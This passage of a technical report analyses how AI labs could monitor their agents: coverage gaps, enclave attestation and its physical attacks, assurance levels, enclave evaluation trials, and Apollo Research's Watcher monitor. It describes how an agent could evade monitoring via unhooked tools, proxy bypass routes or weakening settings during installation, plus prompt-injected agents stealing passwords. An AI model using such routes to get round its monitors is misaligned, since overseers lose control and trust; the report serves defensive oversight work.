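The calculation makes two assumptions. One is that the recall figure, which probably comes from a test set, also holds for the lab's real traffic. The other is that harmful actions are as common in the unmonitored activity as in the rest. The more general formula is

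share caught = recall × share of harmful actions that the monitor sees.

The monitor catches about 47% of all harmful actions if only half of them happen where it can observe them, and none if they all happen elsewhere, regardless of its recall and coverage.

Harmful actions are unlikely to be spread evenly between monitored and unmonitored setups, but it isn't obvious which have more. A sensible lab would attach the monitor to its riskiest agents first, in which case 74% is too low. But unmonitored setups tend to be unusual ones built for a special purpose, perhaps with wider permissions. An agent that wanted to avoid detection and knew which tools had hooks would use the others, so 74% could be far too high for such an agent, though it is reasonable for accidents.

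### Finding the gap with planted tests

An outsider can look for gaps by planting test sessions in which an agent does something harmless that the monitor should certainly flag, such as trying to open a decoy file of fake passwords. If no alert appears, the session may have run along an unmonitored path, where a path is one combination of agent, tool and machine through which a command can run.

Suppose 5% of the paths are unmonitored and the tester picks a path at random for each of 60 sessions. The chance that every session misses the gap is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the tester has about a 95% chance of finding it. To have the same chance of finding a smaller gap, the tester needs about 300 sessions if 1% of the paths are unmonitored, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. An automated system could run that many, but a person on a short visit could not.

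This calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The tester has a complete list of paths to choose from. A path that isn't on the list has no chance of being tested.
- The tester picks each path independently, and the gap stays the same throughout the test.
- The lab and its agents can't recognise the test sessions and treat them differently.
- The monitor never misses a test session that it sees. If it had only 93% recall on the tests, about four of the 60 would produce no alert even with full coverage.
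- The tester can see whether an alert appeared.

The last two are fairly easy to satisfy. The tester could ignore alerts and check whether the session appears in the monitor's own log, which the enclave could sign. The complete list is the difficult part, and it again depends on the person who has seen the whole system. Random tests can show whether the hooks still work on the paths that person found, but they can't replace that person.

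The 5% in this example is also a share of paths, not of activity. One path might carry half of all the commands in the lab, while another is used once a month. A tester who cares about the share of activity should pick paths in proportion to their traffic. If the concern is an agent that hides, the tester should give rarely used paths at least as much chance of being picked as busy ones.

### When the lab owns the machines

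The main objection is that the lab owns the machines. Attestation works only if the secret signing key stays inside the chip, and the chip is in the lab's building. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Anyone with such a key can produce attestations for software running outside an enclave.

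The chipmakers replied that their enclaves were never meant to stop this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) declared physical attacks out of scope and said the company planned no mitigations. Intel had taken the same position on earlier attacks and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It mentioned a mode on newer processors that provides extra protection against some of them, and advised anyone who relies on an enclave to find out how well the machine is physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the later research had not changed the company's view.

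A vendor may still fix a problem it considers out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released mitigations in December 2025 for a different attack that also requires physical access, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

The makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a machine from a large cloud company wants protection from that company's software and from other tenants, and doesn't expect the company to tamper with its own hardware. But a monitor vendor that wants proof that would hold up against a dishonest lab has to allow for hardware tampering, because the lab owns the building where the machines run.

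How much physical attacks on the chip matter depends on whom the vendor distrusts. A lab that wanted to cheat would have little need for one, since it could leave some agents unconnected to the monitor and every attestation would still be accurate. The lab's AI agents normally can't touch the hardware, so they can attack an enclave only through software. Enclaves are designed to resist such attacks, though they do so imperfectly. An enclave is therefore better at protecting a monitor from the lab's agents than from the lab's management.

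### Putting the machines in other hands

Most proposed remedies bring in another party to vouch for the hardware. An attestation shows what code is running but not where, so Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature, based on a separate security chip certified by the data centre's operator, and link it to the enclave's own attestation. The vendor can then tell that the enclave is on a machine in, say, a Google data centre. They treat the operator as a disinterested third party because it would lose far more in reputation and future business if caught tampering than it could gain. They have built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors.

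Intel has designed a simpler version called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A cloud company keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a statement for each machine it owns, and the outsider matches that statement to the identity in the attestation. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* compares the two designs. Flashbots, which runs infrastructure for cryptocurrency trading, helped develop the data-centre proof, so it isn't neutral. Flashbots expects Intel's version to become the standard but knows of no deployment date. It also points out that Intel's version gives no assurance about the host software around the enclave, whereas the data-centre proof can check some of it. However, the data-centre proof requires cloud companies to expose parts of their systems that they may prefer to keep private.

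Both remedies work only if the lab rents its machines, because a lab that owns its data centre would be vouching for its own hardware. A cloud company with a large stake in the lab isn't very independent either. The lab could instead put just the monitor's enclave on a third party's machines and send the traffic there encrypted, without moving its models. That gives up part of the advantage of installing the software at the lab, because the traffic would leave the building, even if nobody outside could read it.

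A lab that wants to keep everything in its own building could let an outside body certify the site. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) describes this option and cites Apple as an example. The certifier confirms where the machines are and that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and intrusion detection reveals later physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical proofs that don't exist yet. They also consider data centres that rival governments all trust, where a verifier could rerun part of the declared work and compare the results.

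Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also puts secrets at greater risk, because an attacker can steal them by breaking any one of the enclaves. A vendor with a secret classifier might therefore prefer to rely on one good enclave.

### What the highest assurance levels ask for

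Brundage and colleagues combine many of these methods in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can justify. AAL-1 is a review of one system over a few weeks or months, and AAL-2 adds deeper access and some continuous monitoring. At both levels, auditors can find mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. The two highest levels are meant to let auditors detect deception too.

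| | AAL-3 (high assurance) | AAL-4 (very high assurance) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | The same, plus short-notice inspections of buildings |
| Main checks | Accounting for computing power; automated detection of changes and undisclosed training | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs; destructive testing of sample hardware |
| Auditors | Several accredited firms over several years | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |
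| What it could miss | Very sophisticated deception, including compromised monitoring tools or hardware | Completely new evasion techniques |
| Earliest readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Both dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that either level could cost several million dollars a year.

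AAL-3 relies heavily on change detection. Automated tools monitor the company's models, deployments and use of computing power, and an important change invalidates the certification until auditors have done a new review. For a vendor's monitor, such a change might be a new agent tool, a different threshold or a new version of the grading model. According to the paper, nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If every change triggered one, a lab that updates its agents daily would never have a valid certification.

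The signals could reach the auditors through a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction, so nobody could use it to send commands back into the lab. It would send out a small, pre-agreed amount of data. A less technical alternative is to embed auditors who see about as much as employees do, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants.

AAL-3 still rests on the assumption that the monitoring tools work as intended, which a vendor would want to establish about its own tools. Auditors attack the verification tools themselves only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to fake attestations, bypass the monitoring and build hidden systems that the auditors don't know about. This would test a vendor's monitor much harder than 60 random sessions would, because the teams would search for gaps instead of relying on a random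 sample to reveal them. The researchers also call for whistleblower bounties, since an employee may know about a hidden system that no instrument would find.

Some of the tools for this work don't exist yet. Outsiders may soon be able to detect a significant change to a model's weights just by querying it. But the paper finds little research on whether they could detect a change to the model's instructions or to the classifiers around it, the parts a monitoring vendor is most likely to supply.

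## Trials of secure enclaves with AI models

As of early December 2026, there is no known public trial of an outside vendor's monitor running in a secure enclave on a lab's machines. The closest evidence comes from four trials in which researchers evaluated a model inside an enclave.

Evaluation and monitoring both require one party's secret model to read another party's secret text, but the lab and the outside firm swap roles. In an evaluation, the lab supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the text, which is its test prompts. In monitoring, the vendor supplies the model (its classifier or grading model) and the lab supplies the text (its agents' logs). An enclave that lets a model read text while hiding each from the other's owner could serve both purposes. But an evaluation is a short job on a fixed set of inputs, whereas a monitor has to run all the time on whatever the agents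 do.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing on private data, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so neither side put a real secret at risk.

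Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of servers holding its real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mocks. Both organisations then read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The real model and data were sent to the enclave in encrypted form, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

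The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation. The team considered this the pilot's main result. The team did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model down, and instead cited an earlier figure of less than 5%.

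The pilot also revealed several gaps:

- The researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a lab would not accept it for an unreleased model.
- The job was tiny. Nobody had tried to schedule a large one across many GPU enclaves, where the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model.
- Participants had to deal with too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which tells people that a connection is secure without showing them the certificates behind it.

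### What Attestable Audits measured

Schnabl and colleagues measured the overhead of their 2025 prototype, which ran a model inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on ordinary processor cores, without a GPU. The model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

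| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's introduction gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but according to the table, that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

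The enclave itself caused very little of the slowdown, reducing speed by only about 10% on the same four cores. The cost per token more than doubled, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine and could not use all of that machine's cores. The rest of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the compression and a shorter context, and the small differences among the first three columns to randomness in the model's answers.

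This setup would be too slow and expensive for a monitor. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 100-token explanation of why a command looks dangerous would take 54 seconds. If the monitor processed just 100 tokens for each of a million actions a day, it would cost $5,800 a day in the enclave and $120 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they left that version for future work. They also complained of poor documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software libraries, which a small vendor would probably find as troublesome as the hardware.

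One part of the design could help a vendor whose classifier is too big for the lab's enclave. An enclave can compress a model and sign a statement linking the smaller copy to the original. The lab would then know that the copy came from the classifier it had agreed to use, but it would still have to test the copy, because compression can make a classifier less accurate.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

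The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with PySyft, the software from the 2024 pilot. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers. In the joint technical report, Trask and colleagues say they know of no case in which a lab gave an outside evaluator its frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

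Flash-Lite is a small model by Google's standards. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google called it the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family at its release. Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor in Google's cloud.

AVERI used prompts that no model had processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons holds prompts back because benchmarks become less useful as models train on them. In MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), the median longevity score for 26 benchmarks is 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scores 75. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

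Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The lab gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. The host can turn the enclave off but has no other special rights.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts. With a standard interface they can skip this step.
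5. Each party uploads its code, with any secret parts blacked out, and its private files.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, and sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance.

In the sixth step, as described earlier, AVERI had to accept Google's code without being able to inspect all of it.

Trask and colleagues published no scores, staff hours or measured slowdown for the trial. Their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from measurements of Gemini. Without the staff hours, a monitor vendor can't estimate what the legal agreements and code review for a similar arrangement would cost. Trask and colleagues also come from the organisations that took part, so the evidence that the system worked is the participants' own. OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early funders.

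Google's role is a bigger limitation. An enclave protects its users from the owner of the machines as long as that owner and the chipmaker don't conspire against them. In this trial, Google owned both the machines and the model, and its services signed and verified the attestations, so AVERI was relying on Google's infrastructure to hide its prompts from Google. AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it, because each build requires private signing keys. However, the source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process.

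This still protects well against prompts slipping into a training set by accident, but less well against a company determined to see them. A vendor running its monitor in a lab's own data centre would be in much the same position as AVERI, with the lab in Google's place, unless someone independent vouched for the hardware.

### Access to a model's internals

Pour Demain's 2026 trial, described earlier, let an evaluator capture activations as well as text, whereas the Gemini evaluators saw only text. The trial ran GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, although Schnabl and colleagues had written a year earlier that GPU enclaves could not span several GPUs. Pour Demain has published a technical brief on the work, and McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil explain the measurements in their post. Tinfoil sells the platform that Pour Demain used, so it benefits if the overhead looks small, but the post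 gives enough detail for readers to work out what took the time.

A GPU gets its instructions from the computer's main processor, and producing one token can take hundreds of them. To save time, the software that runs the model normally records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction per token. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations with small pieces of Python code attached to the model's layers. Replaying a recording skips that code, so the tool has to turn recording off. The main processor then sends every instruction separately, and the enclave has to encrypt the extra traffic between the processor and the GPU.

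Pour Demain measured the slowdown, and McCann-Sayles and Verma break it down by configuration, with enclave protection off and on. The times below, in seconds, are for a model other than GLM-5.1.

| Configuration | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
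| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in the ordinary configuration and by 33.4% with vllm-lens. Copying the activations adds little to the slowdown, which is almost as large without vllm-lens when recording is off.

These percentages leave out most of the slowdown from reading activations this way. Turning recording off makes the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. The configuration with both vllm-lens and protection is about 4.9 times slower than the fastest one in the table. An evaluator can wait five times as long for a result, but a lab is unlikely to let all its internal agents run at a fifth of their normal speed so that a vendor can monitor them.

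McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers the tool reads, but leave this for future work. A probe may also be easier to accommodate than a general research tool. It performs the same simple calculation every time, so engineers could probably include it in the recorded sequence. OpenAI already uses probes in its own monitoring, which suggests reading activations need not be so slow. Nobody has published a test of a vendor's probe doing this inside an enclave.

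### From a single job to continuous monitoring

The speed results are the most applicable to monitoring software. A monitor can be much smaller than the model it watches, so it may fit on one GPU, as Flash-Lite did. Duddu and He ran a language-model monitor in a research prototype with an Intel enclave and a protected H100. Their monitor, Qwen3-8B, checked the output of three other models for private information. To avoid bias, they chose a monitor from a different developer and model family. The tests show that such a monitor can run on this hardware, though they used fixed sets of documents rather than live traffic.

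The delay would also be tolerable. If a monitor takes half a second to check a command, an 11% slowdown adds 0.055 seconds. Over a session of 1,000 commands, the enclave would add 55 seconds to the more than eight minutes the checks themselves take. A vendor trying to reduce latency should therefore start with the monitor. These figures assume that the GPU is free when each command arrives. Waits could be much longer if thousands of agents sent commands at once, and none of the four trials measured performance under such load.

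The Gemini trial is weaker evidence that a vendor can protect its classifier, because Gemini's weights stayed in Google's own cloud, while a monitor vendor would put its model on someone else's machines. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released an open standard for this situation in September 2026. The standard keeps the weights encrypted until a key server has checked the attestation of the particular machine and program that will use them, and it lets the model's owner withdraw access later.

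OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on the GPU. The key server can't tell a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key that an attacker extracted from the chip. A vendor that can withdraw access can also disable a lab's monitoring, whether over an unpaid bill or by mistake, so the lab would want the contract to require advance notice.

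Updates are harder for a monitor than for an evaluation. In the 2024 pilot, two organisations spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on one small computation. At that rate, a vendor that changed its monitor weekly would need about 23 hours of meetings a year, and a vendor that changed it daily would need more than 160. Real reviews would probably take longer, because the pilot used only GPT-2 and five rows of data, which left little to disagree about. Each new version of the code also changes the measurement that both sides have to check. Keeping the rubric and threshold in a separate file would avoid some of this work, but a new grading model or a change to the lab's agent software would still need a review. OpenMined lists a related problem from its work with partners, in which organisations update their copies of the software at different times but still want to work together.

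WhatsApp's AI features show that a company can serve live traffic from enclaves. But Meta both writes the software and runs the service, so it doesn't need a vendor and a lab to agree on each release.

The trials also did not require an enclave to keep data after a job or session ended. The enclave in the 2024 pilot deleted its data at the end of the job, and Schnabl and colleagues start each user session in a fresh enclave so that nothing remains from the last one. A monitor, however, has to keep the history of each agent's session. If the enclave restarts during a session, it loses that history unless it has saved an encrypted copy elsewhere. Someone who controls the machine could then restore an older copy that lacks the most recent steps. Schnabl and colleagues consider this kind of rollback attack, but their prototype never had to preserve a history through a restart.

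A failure would also have different consequences. An evaluator can rerun a test after an enclave crashes, but a lab that loses its monitoring has to either stop its agents or let them work unmonitored. The host's right to turn off the enclave mattered little in the Gemini trial, because using it would only have left the evaluation unfinished. The same right would matter more at a lab, where it would let the host turn off the monitoring.

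Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model changed its own weights or sandbox, because the software would no longer match the attestation. This would help contain agents. But the measurements they describe happen when the software loads, so a later change would go unnoticed unless something measured the running system again. They did not test automatic halting in the Gemini evaluation.

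In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The two will use PySyft and later software to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping the models, data or benchmarks confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. A common procedure for checking attestations and approving code would also help vendors of monitoring software, but the announced work covers evaluations and does not mention continuous monitoring.

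## Installing and running a self-hosted monitor: the case of Watcher

Customers can run Watcher, Apollo Research's monitor for coding agents, on their own machines. Apollo publishes installation guides, update instructions and some test results, so outsiders can see in detail what integration involves. However, these documents come from the vendor and describe enterprise customers whose developers use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Integration would be harder at a lab, because its internal agents may run unreleased models inside software that nobody outside the lab has seen.

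Watcher has two main parts. A client on each developer's machine contains the hooks that intercept an agent's actions. A server stores the sessions, sends actions to grading models and provides a dashboard called the Analyzer. In the hosted version, Apollo Research runs the server and says a developer can get started in under a minute. In the self-hosted version, the customer is responsible for the server.

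### What each side supplies

According to the setup guide in Apollo Research's *Watcher Self-Host*, the vendor provides three container images (one prepares the database, one handles grading and storage, and one is the dashboard). It also provides configuration files that connect the containers, a release tag for the exact version, and access to the registry that holds the images. The customer provides and is responsible for everything else.

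| Item | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|
| Host | Provide a Linux server; four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory are enough for many simultaneous requests |
| Network | Set up a web address, an encryption certificate and a proxy in front of the server |
| Sign-in | Identify every person and every hook that contacts the server |
| Database | Use the bundled PostgreSQL or supply a managed one, version 17 or later |
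| Backups | Schedule them and test that they can be restored |
| Grading models | Obtain keys with access to five named models |
| Clients | Install one for each user on every machine where agents work |

The server can be small because the grading models run elsewhere. A lab that also wanted to host those models would need GPUs.

A lab that installs Watcher creates a searchable archive of its agents' work, which needs protection because it would be valuable to an intruder. Apollo Research's *Security* warns that the stored transcripts can contain source code, file contents and any secrets an agent came across. Watcher keeps them indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit of between 7 and 365 days. Even with a limit, it keeps the graders' written explanations, which can quote the session. Apollo Research's *Deployment example* adds that one type of record can grow by several gigabytes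 a week at a busy organisation.

Sign-in is probably the easiest part to get wrong. In one of the two sign-in modes, the customer's proxy checks each user's identity and adds their name and role to the request. The Watcher server accepts these without checking them, so any program that can reach the server without going through the proxy can claim to be an administrator. The customer has to block that route with a firewall, a secret shared between the proxy and the server, or both. At a lab, the agents that Watcher is supposed to monitor are also on the network, and some of them may be good at finding such routes.

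In the other mode, an outside service called WorkOS handles sign-in through an environment that Apollo runs for the customer. This is less work, but it makes the lab's monitoring depend on two outside companies.

Apollo wrote Watcher's setup guide for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant connects to the server, runs the commands and asks an engineer for anything it can't find out. This saves labour, but an agent that installs the monitor could learn the passwords and weaken the settings. A lab worried about its agents therefore has good reason to have the engineer run the server commands by hand instead.

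### Approving and updating versions

A lab would probably not want a server that holds its agents' transcripts to download software from the internet. Watcher can avoid this by using internal mirrors, which are copies of the approved files on the customer's own systems. Under the procedure in Apollo Research's *Supply chain security*, a separate machine imports the three images into the customer's registry, and the Watcher server needs access only to that registry. The client and its installer can go into a second mirror.

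Apollo also publishes a checksum, or hash, for each release file. A match shows that the customer's copy wasn't corrupted in transit, but not that the file is safe, because someone who had taken over Apollo's release channel could replace both. Apollo acknowledges this and tells customers to rely on their own scanning and approval.

The configuration bundle, the client and the server images have to match, so the customer should approve all three together. Apollo Research's *Update Watcher* gives the order of an update:

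1. Back up the database and the customer's own settings.
2. Unpack the new release and apply those settings to its configuration files, without reusing the old release's files.
3. Run a program that converts the database to the new format.
4. Start the new server.
5. Test it with one developer's machine, then update the other clients.

The conversion cannot be reversed, so the customer has to restore the backup to return to the old version. Some updates also change the clients in ways that make a return impossible.

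Clients installed from the internet and started automatically at login check the server's version about every two hours and install the matching release. Clients installed from a mirror don't, so the customer has to redeploy them. If the customer goes too long without doing so, the server rejects them. Every action these clients submit for grading then gets the maximum risk score, and depending on the settings, Watcher either blocks it or prompts the developer. This is a safe way to fail, but it could halt a lab's agents.

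### Attaching the agents

Customers install the server once, but they have to install a client on every machine where agents work. Large customers can do this with the software that already manages their employees' computers, or build the client into the virtual machines that developers start from.

Coverage can still stop suddenly. According to Apollo Research's *Client deployment*, if the server rejects a client's requests, for example because someone has changed a shared password, the client switches off its hooks. Watcher then stops recording and grading the sessions, and the coding agent's own permission prompts take over. Apollo designed it this way because some customers allow actions whenever grading fails, and their clients would allow every action if the hooks stayed on.

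That is reasonable when a developer is at the keyboard. An unattended agent has nobody to answer a prompt, so it would either stop or, if its own prompts were off, continue unmonitored. If the old password is stored on each machine, someone also has to update it on every one. A routine password change could interrupt monitoring on hundreds of machines at once.

Watcher gives the customer some ways to notice gaps in monitoring. Each client with a person's credentials sends the server a short status report every 15 minutes, which includes whether each supported agent has its hooks. Watcher also keeps records of Claude Code and Codex actions that a client observed but didn't grade. Neither the reports nor the records cover a machine that has no client.

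The coding agent can also limit coverage. Codex requests Watcher's approval only for actions that would have needed the developer's permission anyway, so Codex's permission settings determine which actions Watcher can block. A lab that has built its own agent would need new hooks written with Apollo's software kit. Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* explains that agents differ in the events they expose, so each new one generally needs its own hook package. Writing these hooks may well be the largest engineering task for a lab, and it would recur whenever the agent's software changed.

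A lab could have an up-to-date client on every machine and still block nothing, depending on Watcher's settings. An administrator can put Watcher into one of three modes, according to the guide to custom graders in Apollo Research's *Watcher Self-Host*. In "enforce" mode, it blocks actions. In "observe" mode, it grades actions and records what it would have done, but doesn't block them. In "paused" mode, it doesn't grade actions at all, and even the fixed rules stop working.

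### Ten thousand actions, three stages

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes the part of Watcher that can stop an action before it runs. With default settings and traffic like Apollo's, 10,000 actions would pass through it roughly as follows.

1. **Rules.** Fixed patterns settle about 5,500 actions without using a model. Most are harmless, such as reading a file, but rules can also deny an action outright.
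2. **Triage.** A fast, cheap model scores the other 4,500 from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). It approves about 3,900 and passes about 600 on.
3. **Gateway.** A stronger model scores those 600. It sees more of the session, along with the triage model's assessment and recent human decisions.

Watcher blocks fewer than 10 of the 10,000 actions. It either denies the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else, or asks the developer to decide. At a lab whose agents take a million actions a day, the same proportions would mean 60,000 calls to the strongest model and up to 1,000 blocked actions. Reviewing 1,000 actions at two minutes each would take about 33 hours a day, or the full working time of about four people.

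Triage can approve an action but can't block one. If it wrongly approves an action, the action runs without the stronger model checking it, whereas if it passes on a harmless action, the customer only pays for an unnecessary call to the gateway. Apollo therefore chose a triage model that tends to pass too many actions on to the stronger model.

The score measures how much control the user has already lost, or would lose if the action went ahead. Deleting a production database is a loss of control over the company's systems. An attempt to switch off logging may do little immediate damage, but it is evidence that the user no longer controls the agent. Apollo expects this second kind of failure to become the more common one as agents work for longer on their own.

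Watcher scores an action's likely later consequences as well as its immediate ones. Suppose a web page has tricked an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the agent now asks to read a file of passwords. Reading the file would not leak the passwords, but the agent's next step probably would, so the monitor should give the request a high score.

Apollo has published the whole scale, with examples for each level, so it evidently doesn't regard the scale as its main trade secret. Agents can read it too. Customers can add their own instructions and change the thresholds, but the settings don't let them replace Apollo's two monitors in live blocking. Apollo's remaining trade secrets are probably its exact prompts, its labelled test cases and its experience in choosing models.

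### How well it did in tests

To test whether Watcher catches harmful actions, Apollo ran it on 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. Apollo built this test set by inserting failures of a chosen type and severity into real coding sessions, some its own and some from the SWE-chat dataset. It estimated cost and delay using a separate set of 7,500 actions from its own recent work.

| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
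| Severe actions caught (levels 8–10) | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Harmless actions blocked (levels 1–3) | None | Under 1% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added delay | 6–8% | 8–12% |

Watcher's default version caught every action at levels 9 and 10, so all its misses among severe actions were at level 8. Those misses matter for a lab because Apollo assigns level 8 to agents that seem hijacked, deceptive or working to weaken future control, such as one that creates an unmonitored helper with broad permissions. If the severe cases were spread evenly over the three levels, the default version would have caught about 79% of those at level 8.

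The headline figure also leaves out levels 6 and 7, although the default threshold of 6 is meant to stop those actions too. Level 7 includes overwriting a project's main branch, which most software teams would want to prevent.

Inserted failures have a great advantage over ordinary traffic because the tester knows where they are and can measure recall. Apollo also argues that real sessions give an attacker more opportunities than the simpler environments researchers often use. But this kind of test can't show how often agents cause such failures on their own. It also can't show how well the monitor works against failures its makers didn't anticipate, or against an agent that has studied the monitor and is trying to evade it.

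Two features of the test probably make the result look better than it would be elsewhere. First, Apollo chose the models, context and thresholds for their performance on its own evaluations, so the 92.9% partly reflects how well it tuned Watcher to these cases. Second, AI models produced most of the severity labels. A researcher labelled more than 100 actions by hand, and Apollo then used models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked against those labels, to label many more. The monitor used closely related models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna. If the labelling models and the monitor's models underrate the same kind of harm, the test will count the monitor's mistakes as correct.

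The result for harmless actions is easier to believe. If about 590 of the test actions were harmless (again assuming an even spread), finding no false alarms among them is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. But Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in day-to-day use, and false alarms can't outnumber blocks. This is good evidence about ordinary work at a company like Apollo, but a lab's agents may manage training runs, change security settings and test hacking tools as part of their normal duties, and much of that could look alarming.

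Since the test, Watcher's triage model has also changed from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna, and the server's own triage cutoff has risen from 6 to 8. The higher cutoff has no effect while the customer's threshold for flagging or denying an action is 6 or lower. If a customer raises both the flagging and denial thresholds to 9, triage approves every action it scores below 8 without a second review.

### What it costs

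For a lab that spends $10 million a year on its coding agents, the default version would add $300,000 to $500,000 (3–5%) in grading costs. Lite would add $100,000 to $300,000, but it would miss about 60% more severe actions (11.6 of every 100 instead of 7.1). Lite would also add more time to a ten-hour session, 48 to 72 minutes instead of 36 to 48.

For a company that spends $100,000 a year on agents, grading costs $3,000 to $5,000. Maintaining the server is likely to cost more. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time on Watcher, maintenance costs $25,000. At the lab, the same $25,000 would be small compared with the grading bill, but adapting Watcher to the lab's own agents could take far more of an engineer's time.

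These percentages assume that the customer pays outside companies for both the agents and the grading. A lab runs its own models, so it would have to count the GPUs it uses for monitoring. The percentages also depend on what the agents cost. If the agents ran on a model that cost twice as much for the same work, the grading would cost the same but its percentage would halve.

### Keeping transcripts inside the lab

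With its current default settings, a self-hosted Watcher server sends parts of each session to OpenAI and Anthropic for grading. These can include prompts, the agent's output and the results of its commands. The server sends no telemetry to Apollo Research, which makes Watcher. Still, this setup doesn't fully match what Apollo Research (2026) said when it introduced Watcher in February, that customers could run the monitoring on their own premises so that sensitive logs never left their control.

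An ordinary business may already have contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its coding agents probably already send them the same code. A frontier lab that used the default setup would be sending internal work to competitors. Google would be sending transcripts to both companies. OpenAI could run the triage model itself but would need Anthropic's model for the gateway, and Anthropic would need OpenAI's model for triage.

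A lab that wanted to keep everything inside would have to make several changes:

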